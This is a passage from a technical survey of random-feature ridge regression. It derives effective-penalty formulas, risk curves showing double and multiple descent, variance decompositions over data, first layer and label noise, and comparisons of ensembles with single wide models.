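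So whenever d is not the smallest of d, n and p, *I* = min(n, p)/d, which for isotropic inputs means κ = d/min(n, p) − 1. In the last case, the data-side penalty is κ₁ = κ(p − n)/d. As p decreases to the interpolation threshold at n, κ₁ falls to zero but κ does not, which causes the peak in the risk curves of the next section.

For a given W, the risk again has the form

risk + σ² = (B + σ²) · dκ₁/dλ

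where B is now the risk that the same model would have with unlimited data and a penalty of κ₁. The last section gave that quantity for isotropic inputs. Take d = p = 2n and λ = 0.1. The cubic gives κ = 1.31 and κ₁ = 0.74. The formula for unlimited data, with 0.74 as its penalty, gives B = 0.396, and the slope dκ₁/dλ is 2.10. The risk is therefore 0.83 + 1.10σ². The finite-λ formulas of Moisescu-Pareja and Dohmatob give the same numbers.

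### Estimating the test error from the training error

The leave-one-out argument also has a practical use. Let eᵢ be the error on sample i of a fit made without that sample. The rank-one formula shows that the full fit's error on the same sample is eᵢ/(1 + cᵢ). In other words, including a sample in the training set shrinks the error on it by a factor 1 + c, which is the same for all samples and equals κ₁/λ. The mean of eᵢ² is risk + σ², because sample i was new to the fit that produced eᵢ. Therefore

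training error = (λ/κ₁)² × (risk + σ²)

This holds with or without the random layer. In the example just given, λ/κ₁ = 0.134, so the error on new labels is about 55 times the training error. With σ² = 0.25, the training error is 0.024 and the error on new labels is 1.35.

We can estimate λ/κ₁ without knowing Σ, θ or σ. It equals 1 − df₁/n, and df₁ is close to the trace of Σ̂(Σ̂ + λI)⁻¹. If there is a random layer, ZᵀZ/n replaces Σ̂ in this expression. Dividing the training error by the square of 1 − df₁/n gives generalised cross-validation, which statisticians introduced in the late 1970s. This estimate includes the noise σ², but σ² is the same for every λ and p, so it does not affect comparisons between models.

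When p and d both exceed n and λ tends to zero, the training error and the divisor both vanish, but λ² cancels from the ratio. With K = ZZᵀ/n, what remains is

(1/n) yᵀK⁻²y / ((1/n) tr K⁻¹)²

so the method can estimate the test error of a model that fits its training data perfectly.

Rocks and Mehta's separate calculations of training and test error in the ridgeless limit provide an independent check. Their two expressions differ by a factor of (1 − p/n)² when p is the smallest of n, p and d, and by (1 − d/n)² when d is the smallest, as the identity requires.

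### How researchers prove it

Several methods lead to these equations, and they differ mainly in how much they prove. The claim that every cᵢ is close to its mean needs the most care. Bach proves it for inputs of the form Σ^(1/2)z, where z has independent entries with tails no heavier than a Gaussian's. The entries of W must satisfy the same condition. Neither they nor the inputs need to be Gaussian, and Bach's simulations use entries of +1 and −1. Bach's theorem for random features covers the ridgeless limit, and its proof averages over the data first when p < n and over the features first when p > n.

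Later work has weakened the assumptions. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026) assumes directly that quadratic forms such as xᵀAx are rarely far from their means, and allows infinitely many input dimensions. *Double Descent in Quantum Kernel Ridge Regression* (2026) also relies on concentration of the features instead of assuming they are Gaussian.

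Rocks and Mehta use the cavity method, a physics technique similar to the leave-one-out argument. It calculates how the fit changes when one sample, one input or one feature is added or removed. Physicists normally assume the concentration that Bach proves. The replica method, also from physics, averages the m-th power of a quantity for whole numbers m, then treats m as continuous and lets it go to zero. That last step has no general justification, so a replica calculation alone is not a proof, although its answers for ridge regression agree with the rigorous ones.

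Free probability gives the shortest derivation. Two large random matrices are roughly "free" if one is randomly rotated relative to the other. Each has a function called the S-transform, and the S-transform of a product of free matrices is the product of their S-transforms. *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* shows that each source of multiplicative noise multiplies the penalty by its own S-transform. This factor is 1/(1 − (d/n)*I*) for the data and 1/(p/d − *I*) for the random layer, and κ is λ multiplied by both factors. With several random linear layers, each layer contributes one such factor. The derivation, which is careful but not fully rigorous, sums an infinite series of diagrams, keeps the terms that matter for large matrices and assumes that the traces settle to fixed values. The preprint's combined equation for isotropic inputs has a misprint in the data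 factor, but the general equation it starts from is correct.

The method of linear pencils deals with the fact that X and W each appear twice in the random-feature resolvent. It builds a larger matrix in which each random matrix appears only linearly, and recovers the resolvent as one block of its inverse. For plain ridge regression, (Σ̂ + λI)⁻¹ is the top-left block of the inverse of

| | |
| --- | --- |
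| λI | Xᵀ/√n |
| X/√n | −I |

The larger matrix has a simpler pattern of correlations, and its average inverse approximately satisfies a fixed-point equation known as the Dyson equation. Latourelle-Vigeant and Paquette (2023) made this rigorous in *Dyson Equation for Correlated Linearizations and Test Error of Random Features Regression*. They proved that the equation has exactly one admissible solution and used it to find the test error of random-feature regression, including with nonlinear features, for given training and test sets. The proof requires the randomness to come from a Gaussian source, the feature matrices to have norms that are bounded on average, and the solution to be stable under small changes to the equation. There is no simple general test for stability, so anyone who applies the method to a new model has to check it again.

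*Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026) also starts from a Dyson equation, but states its theorems for the deterministic equivalent. It assumes, rather than proves, that the random network follows this equivalent, and supports the assumption mainly with simulations.

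## Risk curves when samples, inputs and features are comparable in number

For isotropic inputs and Gaussian W, the equation for the effective penalty leads to a closed formula for the ridgeless risk. Its form depends on which of the three numbers is smallest:

| Smallest number | Risk as λ → 0 |
| --- | --- |
| p | (1 − p/d)/(1 − p/n) + σ²p/(n − p) |
| n | (1 − n/d)/(1 − n/p) + σ²(n/(d − n) + n/(p − n)) |
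| d | σ²d/(n − d) |

Rocks and Mehta derived all three formulas with the cavity method. The two that apply when p or n is smallest are also special cases of a theorem by Bach.

### Where the terms come from

Suppose p is the smallest. As with unlimited data, the features miss a share 1 − p/d of the target. The missed part acts as extra label noise, so what remains is ordinary least squares with p coefficients and noise of variance 1 − p/d + σ². Least squares multiplies the noise variance by p/(n − p), so

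risk = (1 − p/d) + (1 − p/d + σ²) · p/(n − p)

which rearranges to the formula in the table. With everything Gaussian, replacing n − p by n − p − 1 makes this exact at finite sizes. For n = 100, d = 200, p = 50 and σ² = 0.1, the exact risk is 1.617 and the limiting formula gives 1.600.

If n is the smallest, the fit passes through all n labels. This pins down the fitted weight vector within the span of the training inputs, where its only error comes from label noise and equals σ²n/(d − n). The labels carry no information about the other d − n directions, which hold a share 1 − n/d of the target. The fit still puts some random weight on them, because each feature mixes directions inside the span with directions outside it. Adding the expected squared length of this random weight gives

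risk = (1 − n/d) + σ²n/(d − n) + (1 − n/d + σ²) · n/(p − n)

The last term is large when p is just above n, because there are barely enough features to fit the labels and fitting them requires huge readout weights. The term vanishes as p grows, leaving the risk of minimum-norm regression on the raw inputs. Bach points out that one can compute the estimator in this limit directly as θ̂ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y, without solving a problem with a very large p.

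If d is the smallest, the features can express every linear function, and exactly one of them fits the data best. The fit is then ordinary least squares on the raw inputs, whatever W is.

Without label noise, swapping n and p leaves the risk unchanged. For example, 100 samples with 300 features give the same risk as 300 samples with 100 features.

### Double descent in numbers

In this example, the input dimension is twice the number of samples (d = 2n) and σ² = 0.1. Always predicting zero gives a risk of 1. The bias and variance below come from averaging over the training inputs, the label noise and W.

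| p/n | Training error | Squared bias | Variance | Risk | Risk if σ² = 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.34 | 1.15 | 1.13 |
| 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.56 | 1.04 | 1.60 | 1.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.07 | 0.30 | 6.10 | 6.40 | 5.50 |
| 1.1 | 0 | 0.25 | 6.35 | 6.60 | 5.50 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.95 | 1.20 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| ∞ | 0 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

The risk is infinite at p = n, with or without label noise. Most of the peak in this example remains when the labels are noiseless, since the risk at p = 0.9n is then already 5.5. The part of the target that the features cannot express raises the risk in the same way as label noise.

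Past the threshold, the average fitted weights equal the true weights multiplied by n/d, regardless of the number of features. The squared bias therefore stays at (1 − n/d)² = 0.25, and the second descent comes entirely from falling variance.

During the descent, the risk falls below 1, the risk of always predicting zero, only when p reaches 2.5n. With enough label noise it would never fall below 1, because even the infinitely wide model beats predicting zero only if σ² < 1 − n/d, which is 0.5 here.

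Other definitions of bias split the same risk differently. Under Rocks and Mehta's definition, the squared bias is 0.5 at p = n and falls gradually to 0.25 as p grows, so a fall in bias accounts for a small part of the second descent. Under Bach's, the entire last column is bias, which diverges at the threshold.

### Three phases

Rocks and Mehta treat the three regimes as phases, like those of a physical material. When n is the smallest of n, d and p, the model is overparameterised and the training error is zero, while the other two phases are underparameterised. The bias is large when p is the smallest and minimal when d is the smallest. For a linear target, the minimal bias is zero. A nonlinear target adds the variance of its nonlinear part to the bias, and that part also acts as extra label noise.

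At every boundary between phases, the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of ZᵀZ goes to zero. This happens because large random matrices tend to have singular values near zero when they are square, and a different matrix becomes square at each boundary: Z at p = n, X at n = d and W at p = d. The risk diverges at the boundaries where Z or X is square but stays finite where W is square, as it did with unlimited data.

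With linear features, the risk has no peak in p when n exceeds d. It changes monotonically from 1 at p = 0 to σ²d/(n − d) at p = d, and adding more features then has no effect. Between p = 0 and p = d, the risk rises if n is less than (1 + σ²)d and falls if n is greater. Rocks and Mehta describe a steady decrease, which is correct for their example, where n = 2d, σ² = 0.1 and the risk falls to 0.1. With the same noise but n = 1.05d, the risk rises from 1 to 2.

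### Why the first descent needs unequal directions

The classical U shape is missing from the table above. The risk rises from the very first feature, and no model with p below n beats predicting zero. Bach shows that this is a consequence of isotropic inputs. For a general input covariance Σ and p below both n and d, the ridgeless risk is

risk = (M(p) + σ²p/n) / (1 − p/n), where M(p) = κθᵀΣ(Σ + κI)⁻¹θ

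and κ is the value at which the degrees of freedom df₁ equal p. M(p) is the risk that a model with p features would have with unlimited data. It falls as features are added, while dividing by 1 − p/n pushes the risk up. For isotropic inputs M(p) = 1 − p/d, which falls too slowly to win when d exceeds n.

If a few directions carry most of the input variance, a small number of random features can already capture much of the signal, and M(p) drops quickly at first. Scale θ so that predicting zero still has a risk of 1. Expanding the formula for small p then shows that the risk starts by falling if

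n > (1 + σ²) · tr Σ / θᵀΣ²θ

When θ is spread evenly over the directions, the ratio on the right is (tr Σ)²/tr Σ², a standard measure of the effective number of directions. It equals d for isotropic inputs and is smaller otherwise. Bach's simulations use 200 samples and 400 input dimensions. When the variances of the directions are proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, the ratio is 26 and the curve is clearly U-shaped. When the variances are equal, the ratio is 400 and the curve is no longer U-shaped.

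When p exceeds n and d does too, Bach's formula becomes

risk = (B + σ²df₂/n) / (1 − df₂/n) + (M(n) + σ²) · n/(p − n)

where B = κ²θᵀΣ(Σ + κI)⁻²θ, and κ is now the value at which df₁ = n. Only the last term depends on p, and it always falls. Past the threshold, more features are therefore always better.

The next table compares the isotropic example with a concentrated one. In the concentrated case, a tenth of the directions have variance 9 and the rest have variance 1/9, so the average is still 1. Both have d = 2n, σ² = 0.1 and an evenly spread θ.

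| p/n | Risk, isotropic | Risk, concentrated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 1.07 | 0.70 |
| 0.2 | 1.15 | 0.46 |
| 0.4 | 1.40 | 0.34 |
| 0.5 | 1.60 | 0.37 |
| 0.9 | 6.40 | 1.68 |
| 1.1 | 6.60 | 1.88 |
| 2 | 1.20 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| ∞ | 0.60 | 0.19 |

The concentrated column has the full double descent shape. The U-shaped part reaches its minimum risk of 0.34 near p = 0.38n. The risk falls below that minimum in the second descent once p exceeds about 2.2n, so here the best very large model beats the best small one.

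In the limit of infinite width, label noise adds σ²df₂/(n − df₂) to the risk, which is 1.2σ² for the concentrated inputs. More data will not remove this contribution if df₂ stays a fixed fraction of n, which Bach says is the case in many standard situations. The contribution is negligible in an overparameterised fit only if df₂ is far below df₁ = n. That requires an unusual covariance, such as one with a few strong directions and a vast number of very weak ones.

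These are limiting formulas, so Bach also checked them at finite sizes. With 10 samples, individual runs scattered widely around the predicted curve, and with 1,000 they stayed close to it. Bach conjectures that the error shrinks like 1/√n for a single run and like 1/n for the average over many runs.

### The formula for any penalty

Moisescu-Pareja and Dohmatob give the risk for any λ. Their result looks simpler if written with df₁ and df₂, both evaluated at the effective penalty κ, and with B as above:

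risk + σ² = ((1 − df₂/p)(B + σ²) + C) / Δ

C = κ · ((df₁ − df₂)/p) · θᵀΣ²(Σ + κI)⁻²θ

Δ = (1 − df₂/p)(1 − df₂/n) − (df₁ − df₂)²/(np)

B is the squared bias. If p is infinite, C vanishes and the formula reduces to the one for plain ridge regression. If n is infinite, the risk is B + C/(1 − df₂/p), so C accounts for the variance that W causes even with unlimited data.

The risk can diverge only where the denominator Δ is zero. Since df₁ cannot exceed n or p, the product (n − df₂)(p − df₂) is at least (df₁ − df₂)², so Δ is never negative. When d exceeds n, Δ is zero only if df₁ = n = p, which happens only at the interpolation threshold without a penalty. A single population therefore produces only one infinite peak as p varies, however unequal the input directions are. This does not rule out finite bumps elsewhere.

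### Alignment, plateaus and cliffs

Whether finite bumps occur depends on how the target is aligned with the inputs. In *Anisotropic Random Feature Regression in High Dimensions*, Mel and Pennington (2022) studied Gaussian inputs with any covariance and possibly nonlinear features. They call one target more strongly aligned than another if it puts relatively more of its squared weight on high-variance directions, meaning that the ratio of its squared weight to the other target's never decreases as the variance of the direction increases. A target is "aligned" if it is at least as strongly aligned as one with evenly spread weights. The comparison holds the total signal strength fixed.

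They prove that stronger alignment lowers the risk, the bias and the ratio of bias to variance, though it need not lower the variance itself. For the ridgeless model, they also prove that bias never rises with p, and that variance never rises with p past the threshold. If the target is aligned, the ridgeless risk curve has at most two turning points between its ends, so it can show double descent but not a third descent. Most of their curves for targets that favour the weak directions also had at most two turning points, but a second peak appeared in the most extreme cases, with three widely separated levels of input variance.

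A large gap between levels can also make the risk drop steeply. In one example, half of the directions have 100,000 times the variance of the other half, and the risk is nearly flat over a wide range of p before it drops at p = d/2. This follows from the equation df₁ = p. When κ lies anywhere in the gap between the two variances, df₁ is close to d/2, because the fit captures all of the strong directions and none of the weak ones. A slight increase in p past d/2 therefore moves κ from the top of the gap to the bottom, where the model begins to pick up the weak directions. These steep drops remain even with the best λ.

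Mel and Pennington found several peaks in the risk as the number of samples n varies, at points set by the number of directions in each level. Bach's formulas show why n and p behave differently here. Below the threshold, the noise term is σ²p/(n − p), which does not depend on Σ. In a very wide model, it is σ²df₂/(n − df₂), and df₂ comes close to n whenever n matches the number of strong directions. If half of the directions have 10,000 times the variance of the others, label noise adds about 50σ² to the risk at n = d/2, far from the usual threshold at n = d. Stronger nonlinearity in the features flattens these peaks, starting with those from the weakest directions.

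### Extra peaks from mixed data

All the results so far assume that every sample comes from the same population. Moisescu-Pareja and Dohmatob instead study a training set that combines several sources, each with its own input covariance but all sharing the target θ. The leave-one-out argument then gives a different constant cᵢ for each source, and a system of coupled equations replaces the single equation for κ.

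Suppose n₁ samples have covariance Σ and n₂ samples have covariance εΣ, where ε is tiny. There is no label noise, θ is evenly spread, and d exceeds the total n = n₁ + n₂. Letting λ and then ε go to zero, the risk on the first source is

| Range of p | Risk on the first source |
| --- | --- |
| below n₁ | M(p) / (1 − p/n₁) |
| between n₁ and n | M(p) · n₂p / ((p − n₁)(n − p)) |
| above n | M(n) / (1 − n/p) |

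For p below n₁, the risk is exactly that of a model trained on the first source alone. The second source's inputs and labels are so small that errors on them hardly affect the fit. At p = n₁ the model becomes able to fit the first source exactly, and the risk peaks as at an ordinary interpolation threshold. The model uses further features to fit the second source, until at p = n it fits all the data and the usual peak occurs.

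For any ε above zero, the extra peak is finite. Its height is about (M(n₁)/2)·√(n₁/(n₂ε)), so it grows slowly as the scales separate. The peak appears only when the scales are quite far apart. For isotropic inputs with d = 2n and two sources of equal size, the exact expression in the paper's appendix gives no extra peak until ε falls below about 0.03. At ε = 0.01, the risk reaches 4.6 near p = n/2 and dips to 3.5 before rising to the main peak. At ε = 0.0001, the extra peak is about 38 high.

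With isotropic inputs the risk still has no initial descent, so these examples have two peaks but only two descents. To get triple descent, Moisescu-Pareja and Dohmatob let the variances of the directions fall as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and require n₁ to exceed (tr Σ)²/tr Σ². This is the previous example's condition for an initial descent, applied to the first source without label noise. For more sources at widely separated scales, ordered from largest to smallest, they state that peaks appear at n₁, n₁ + n₂, n₁ + n₂ + n₃ and so on, as long as these totals stay below d. They omit the proof for three or more sources, saying that it is analogous to the proof for two.

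A simulation used four isotropic sources with 50, 100, 200 and 250 samples and variances of 1, 10⁻³, 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁷, respectively. The risk peaked near p = 50, 150, 350 and 600, as predicted.

The next experiments used real images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, but the labels were still artificial, generated without noise by a random linear function of the pixels. Each training set had 500 images. One group kept its original pixel values, while the other had its variance reduced by a factor of 1,000 for MNIST or 100,000 for CIFAR-10. For both data sets, an extra peak appeared near p = n₁ and moved as n₁ increased from 125 to 250 to 375, while the main peak stayed at 500. The effect therefore does not require Gaussian inputs, but the experiments do not show that it occurs without rescaling the data.

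Differences in the shape of the covariance might be more common in practice, and they can also create a peak. In a simulation with 1,000 samples and 2,000 inputs, the variance along direction j fell as 1/j for one source and as 1/j^2.2 for the other. The extra peak appeared at the sample size of the source with the flatter spectrum (1/j). In a similar test on images, where a nonlinear transformation flattened the spectrum of one group, the peak appeared at the size of the steeper group. Flatness alone does not determine which group the model fits first. The formulas for two sources do not cover these cases, because they assume that one covariance is a multiple of the other.

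*The Zero Pattern of a Design Matrix Drives Multiple Descent* (2026) finds a related effect in regression with a vanishing penalty, where the samples may also have different covariances. Some of these covariances may contain zeros, and the pattern of zeros determines how many peaks occur and where.

Moisescu-Pareja and Dohmatob also conclude that the model can be unfair near the extra peak, where the error on the first group can be very large while the error on the second is very small. In the case they analyse, however, the second group's labels are smaller by the same factor as its inputs. The model's risk on the second group is ε times its risk on the first, but the risk of predicting zero is also ε times as large for the second group. Relative to that baseline, the model does equally badly on both. Their motivating example is two hospitals that record the same measurements in different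 units. If only the units of the inputs differ, the hospitals need different weights to predict the same outcome, so they do not share a target, which the formulas above require.

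## Which sources of randomness produce the variance

Papers on this model report the same risk but differ on whether the bias peaks at the interpolation threshold, because they average over different sources of randomness. The three sources are the training inputs X, the first layer W and the label noise. The running example in this section has isotropic inputs, Gaussian W, d = p = 2n, σ² = 0.1 and no penalty, which gives a risk of 1.20.

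### What counts as bias

Mei and Montanari average over the label noise alone, as Bach does. Their bias is therefore the risk at σ² = 0, including the peak, and it contains all the error that comes from an unlucky draw of X or W.

Rocks and Mehta average over X and the noise but hold W fixed. Ruben, Tong and colleagues (2024), in *No Free Lunch From Random Feature Ensembles*, do the opposite, averaging over W for a given training set. Lin and Dobriban average over everything, as do Adlam and Pennington (2020), in *Understanding Double Descent Requires a Fine-Grained Bias-Variance Decomposition*. In the running example, the four conventions give very different numbers:

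| Average over | Squared bias | Variance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Label noise | 1.000 | 0.200 |
| W | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| X and label noise | 0.333 | 0.867 |
| X, W and label noise | 0.250 | 0.950 |

Averaging over an additional ingredient can move error from bias to variance, but never the other way.

Adlam and Pennington object to the first convention because they think bias should measure how wrong the model's assumptions are, and a more flexible model should not have more bias. The ridgeless bias meets this requirement when all the randomness is averaged over, because it then never rises with p. They concede that the first convention is attractive in one respect, since its variance vanishes when the labels are noiseless. In *Double Trouble in Double Descent*, d'Ascoli, Refinetti and colleagues (2020) accept the first convention for a modeller who is given one set of random features. For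 a neural network, they count the effect of W as variance, as Lin and Dobriban do.

### Main effects and interactions

Averaging over all the sources of randomness together gives a variance of 0.95 but doesn't show how much each source contributes. Lin and Dobriban, and independently Adlam and Pennington, separated these contributions using the analysis of variance, a standard tool of experimental statistics.

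The main effect of X is the variance that remains after averaging the predictor over W and the noise. For a predictor f̂ at a new input,

V_X = Var(E[f̂ | X])

and the main effect of W, V_W, has the same form. The interaction of X and W is what the two explain together beyond their main effects:

V_XW = Var(E[f̂ | X, W]) − V_X − V_W

The three-way interaction is the variance that remains after subtracting all main effects and two-way interactions. Each term is also averaged over new inputs.

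Two sources of randomness can interact without either having a main effect. Suppose s and t are independent coin flips, each +1 or −1 with equal probability. If the prediction is s + t, each flip has a main effect of 1 and there is no interaction. If the prediction is st, averaging over either flip gives zero whatever the value of the other, so both main effects are zero and the whole variance of 1 is interaction.

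Adlam and Pennington prove that this is the only split that treats all sources alike and in which the terms for any group of sources add up to the variance the group explains. None of the terms can be negative, so Adlam and Pennington draw the terms as areas in a Venn diagram.

Three sources of randomness give seven variance terms, but the main effect of label noise and its interaction with W are both zero here. If every training input changes sign, so does the noise's contribution to the fitted weights. Gaussian inputs are equally likely to have either sign, so this contribution averages to zero over X for any given noise and W. Label noise therefore adds to the variance only through interactions that involve X. Removing the noise would still cut the risk from 1.20 to 1.00.

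### Calculating the five terms

Start with the terms that do not involve W. When p exceeds n and there is no penalty, averaging the fit over W gives minimum-norm regression on the raw inputs. The formulas for plain ridge regression then give

- squared bias = (1 − n/d)² = 0.250
- V_X = (n/d)(1 − n/d) = 0.250
- the interaction of data and noise = σ²n/(d − n) = 0.100

The main effect of W takes more work. For a given W, averaging over training sets yields the fit that the same model would produce with unlimited data and a penalty of κ₁. Write b = κ/(1 + κ). By the formulas for unlimited data, with κ₁ in place of λ, this averaged fit has a risk of b − κ₁(db/dκ₁). Subtracting the squared bias b² leaves

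V_W = b(1 − b)(1 − s), where s = (κ₁/κ)(dκ/dκ₁)

This is the isotropic case of a general formula in *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression*. When n is the smallest of the three numbers, κ = d/n − 1 and so b = 1 − n/d. Differentiating κ₁ = κ(p/d − 1/(1 + κ)) gives s = (p − n)/(p − n²/d), and therefore

V_W = (n/p)(n/d)(1 − n/d)² / (1 − n²/(pd))

In the running example, s is 2/3 and V_W is 0.083. Adding the squared bias to V_W gives 0.333, which matches the bias that Rocks and Mehta obtain by the cavity method.

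The same preprint has a shorter formula for this regime. Both formulas give 0.083 here, but as p grows, the general formula tends to zero while the shorter one tends to 0.125. The shorter formula must contain a misprint, because a first layer with infinitely many features adds no variance through its randomness.

Subtraction gives the remaining interactions. The squared bias and the two main effects account for 0.583 of the noiseless risk of 1.000, so the interaction of data and first layer is 0.417. Label noise adds 0.200 to the risk, with 0.100 from the interaction of data and noise and 0.100 from the three-way interaction.

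The next table repeats the calculation for other model sizes, still with d = 2n and σ² = 0.1.

| p/n | Squared bias | Data | First layer | Data with first layer | Data with noise | All three | Risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.563 | 0.080 | 0.188 | 0.670 | 0.014 | 0.086 | 1.60 |
| 0.9 | 0.303 | 0.206 | 0.248 | 4.744 | 0.068 | 0.832 | 6.40 |
| 1.1 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.208 | 4.792 | 0.100 | 1.000 | 6.60 |
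| 2 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.083 | 0.417 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 1.20 |
| 4 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.036 | 0.131 | 0.100 | 0.033 | 0.80 |
| ∞ | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0 | 0 | 0.100 | 0 | 0.60 |

Below the threshold, V_W is (p/d)(1 − p/d), the variance that Yang and colleagues found with unlimited data. This is because least squares with fewer features than samples is unbiased, so averaging it over training sets gives exactly the unlimited-data fit. Swapping n and p swaps the main effects of the data and the first layer, so these effects are equal at p = n, where both are 0.25.

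### The peak comes from an interaction

Only the two terms that involve both X and W diverge at p = n. Adlam and Pennington also prove this for nonlinear features. One of these terms, the interaction between the data and the first layer, does not depend on label noise, so the peak remains even when the labels are noiseless.

Near p = n, the near-zero singular value of Z = XWᵀ produces a large error in one direction. The error's direction and sign depend jointly on X and W. For a fixed first layer W, the errors from different training sets X point in different directions and cancel when averaged. The same happens when X is fixed and W varies. The large errors therefore appear in neither main effect, just as neither coin has a main effect on the product st.

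Lin and Dobriban also find that the interaction of data and first layer dominates near the threshold, although their W has orthonormal rows. The choice of W matters more away from the threshold. At p = d, an orthonormal W only rotates the inputs, which does not affect ridge regression. Every term involving W is then zero, and the risk in the running example would be 0.60. A Gaussian W of the same size stretches some directions and shrinks others, which doubles the risk to 1.20.

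### How the order of averaging assigns blame

d'Ascoli and colleagues split the variance in sequence. They average over the label noise first and record how much variance disappears, then average over W, and finally over X. Each source gets the credit for its interactions with all the sources that come after it. In this order the label noise and the first layer diverge at the threshold, while the contribution of the data stays finite. d'Ascoli and colleagues conclude that the peak is entirely due to noise and initialisation.

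Another order would have led to another conclusion. For the running example, the possible orders give these results:

| Order of averaging | Data | First layer | Label noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Noise, first layer, data | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.200 |
| Noise, data, first layer | 0.667 | 0.083 | 0.200 |
| First layer, noise, data | 0.250 | 0.600 | 0.100 |
| First layer, data, noise | 0.350 | 0.600 | 0 |
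| Data, then the others in either order | 0.867 | 0.083 | 0 |

The first layer accounts for 63% of the variance in some rows and 9% in others. Lin and Dobriban show the same reversal with p = 0.8d and a small penalty. When d is less than 2n, the first layer dominates in the order used by d'Ascoli and colleagues, but the data dominate if the last two steps are swapped.

Adlam and Pennington make a similar criticism of *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff*, which divided variance into a part "due to sampling" and a part "due to optimization". For random features, that division puts the whole divergence into the optimisation part, but conditioning on the first layer instead of the data would put it all into the sampling part.

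The sequential numbers are still correct under a narrower interpretation. The 0.500 in the first row is the variance that averaging over W would remove if the labels were noiseless. It is not the effect of W alone, because 0.417 of the 0.500 is shared with the data.

d'Ascoli and colleagues explain the divergence without label noise by the nonlinearity of their features, which leaves a part of the target's behaviour that the model cannot capture and treats as noise. That explanation suits their example, which has n = d. With linear features, a noiseless target and n = d, the risk has no peak at p = n. When d exceeds n, however, linear features produce the peak too, because at the threshold there are still too few of them to express the whole target.

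### Averaging over first layers

With unlimited data, averaging the predictions of an ensemble of K networks divides the whole variance by K. When the networks share a limited training set, averaging divides only the terms that involve W. In the running example, those terms add up to 0.60, so two networks have a risk of 0.90, ten have 0.66, and an infinite ensemble has 0.60. The infinite ensemble's remaining risk consists of the squared bias, the main effect of the data, and the interaction of data and noise. Both divergent terms involve W, so an infinite ensemble has no peak at p = n. Beyond that threshold, its risk does not depend on p.

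The remaining 0.60 is also the risk of a single infinitely wide network. For any λ, the average over W is a ridge regression on the raw inputs with a penalty of λκ/κ₁. Past the threshold this penalty vanishes as λ goes to zero. Below the threshold it tends to

(d/p − 1)(1 − p/n)

so averaging many unpenalised small models has the same effect as penalising one large model. With p = n/2 in the example, the penalty is 1.5 and the risk of the infinite ensemble is 0.66.

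d'Ascoli and colleagues describe this extra regularisation as detrimental. With very few features it is, since the penalty grows without bound as p shrinks. But a moderate amount can help when labels are noisy. At p = 0.85n, the infinite ensemble in the example has a risk of 0.574, slightly better than the 0.60 of an infinitely wide network without a penalty.

Averaging over W does not remove every peak. If p exceeds d and the number of samples varies instead of the number of features, the risk peaks at n = d. This peak comes from the interaction of data and noise, not from the first layer, and the interaction contributes σ²n/(d − n) to the risk when n < d.

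Averaging over training sets would remove either peak. Adlam and Pennington consider drawing several independent training sets and several first layers, fitting a model to every combination, and averaging the predictions. Terms that involve only the data shrink with the number of training sets, terms that involve only W shrink with the number of first layers, and the divergent terms shrink with the product of the two numbers. In simulations with 16,384 samples and tanh features, either kind of averaging lowered the peak.

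For a fixed number of fitted models, the best ratio of training sets to first layers is (V_X + the interaction of data and noise)/V_W. In the example, this ratio is 0.5 at p = n/2 and 4.2 at p = 2n, so small models gain more from extra first layers and large ones from extra training sets.

The calculation counts only the computation needed for fitting and ignores the extra data that fresh training sets require. Someone with four training sets could instead combine them and fit one model. In the running example, averaging over four training sets and infinitely many first layers gives a risk of 0.34, of which 0.25 is squared bias that averaging cannot reduce. A single model with the same p = d features, fitted to all 4n samples, has a risk of 0.10.

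### One large model or many small ones

An ensemble of K networks with p features each has Kp features in total, which could instead be put in a single network. d'Ascoli and colleagues compared the two options for K = 2 with almost no penalty. The single network did better with plenty of data, but the ensemble did better over a range of sample sizes, because doubling the features had moved the single network close to its interpolation threshold.

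The ridgeless formulas show both outcomes. When p exceeds n, the risk of a single network is 0.60 + 0.60n/(p − n) in the example with d = 2n. For a total of Kp features, the amounts above 0.60 are

- 0.60n/(Kp − n) for one large network
- 0.60n/(Kp − Kn) for K small ones

so the large network always wins. With 4n features in total, it has a risk of 0.80, against 0.90 for two networks of 2n. The gap closes quickly as the networks grow. With 40n features in total, both options have a risk of about 0.62. If the total is only n, however, the large network sits exactly at the threshold and its risk is infinite, while two networks of n/2 features have a risk of 1.13.

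The ensemble's advantage depends on leaving out the penalty. Ruben and colleagues prove that if each option uses its best λ, dividing a fixed number of features among more networks always increases the risk. Their theorem covers inputs with unequal variances and any target the model can partly learn. It applies to the deterministic equivalent of the risk. For nonlinear features, it also assumes that Gaussian projections can replace them, and they cite a rigorous justification for this only for a single network. With n features in total in the example, the best penalties reduce the risk to 0.866 for the large network and 0.876 for the two small ones.

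The proof compares widening a network with adding another one, while adjusting λ to keep the bias constant. Both reduce the variance, but widening reduces it faster. A second theorem in the paper states that more samples, more features per network and more networks each lower the risk when λ is tuned. An ensemble of smaller networks can therefore match a larger network only if it uses at least as many features in total.

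Ruben and colleagues tested the prediction on CIFAR-10 images sorted into two groups, using features of the form max(0, ·). They divided 1,024 features among varying numbers of networks, and the lowest achievable error rose with each division. With small training sets, the increase was slight until each network had only about as many features as there were samples. With large training sets, the width of each network limited performance, and splitting raised the error more.

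Ensembles can still require less computation. d'Ascoli and colleagues point out that fitting a network requires inverting a p × p matrix, which takes work roughly proportional to p³, so K small networks need about 1/K² as much work as one large one. This saving disappears when p is well above n, because ridge regression can then use an n × n matrix instead. Ruben and colleagues still find ensembles attractive partly because the small networks can run in parallel. In their experiments with 8,192 training images, ensembles also came close to the best error over a wider range of λ than the single network did, so they may be safer when λ can't be tuned carefully.

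## How the ridge penalty changes the curve

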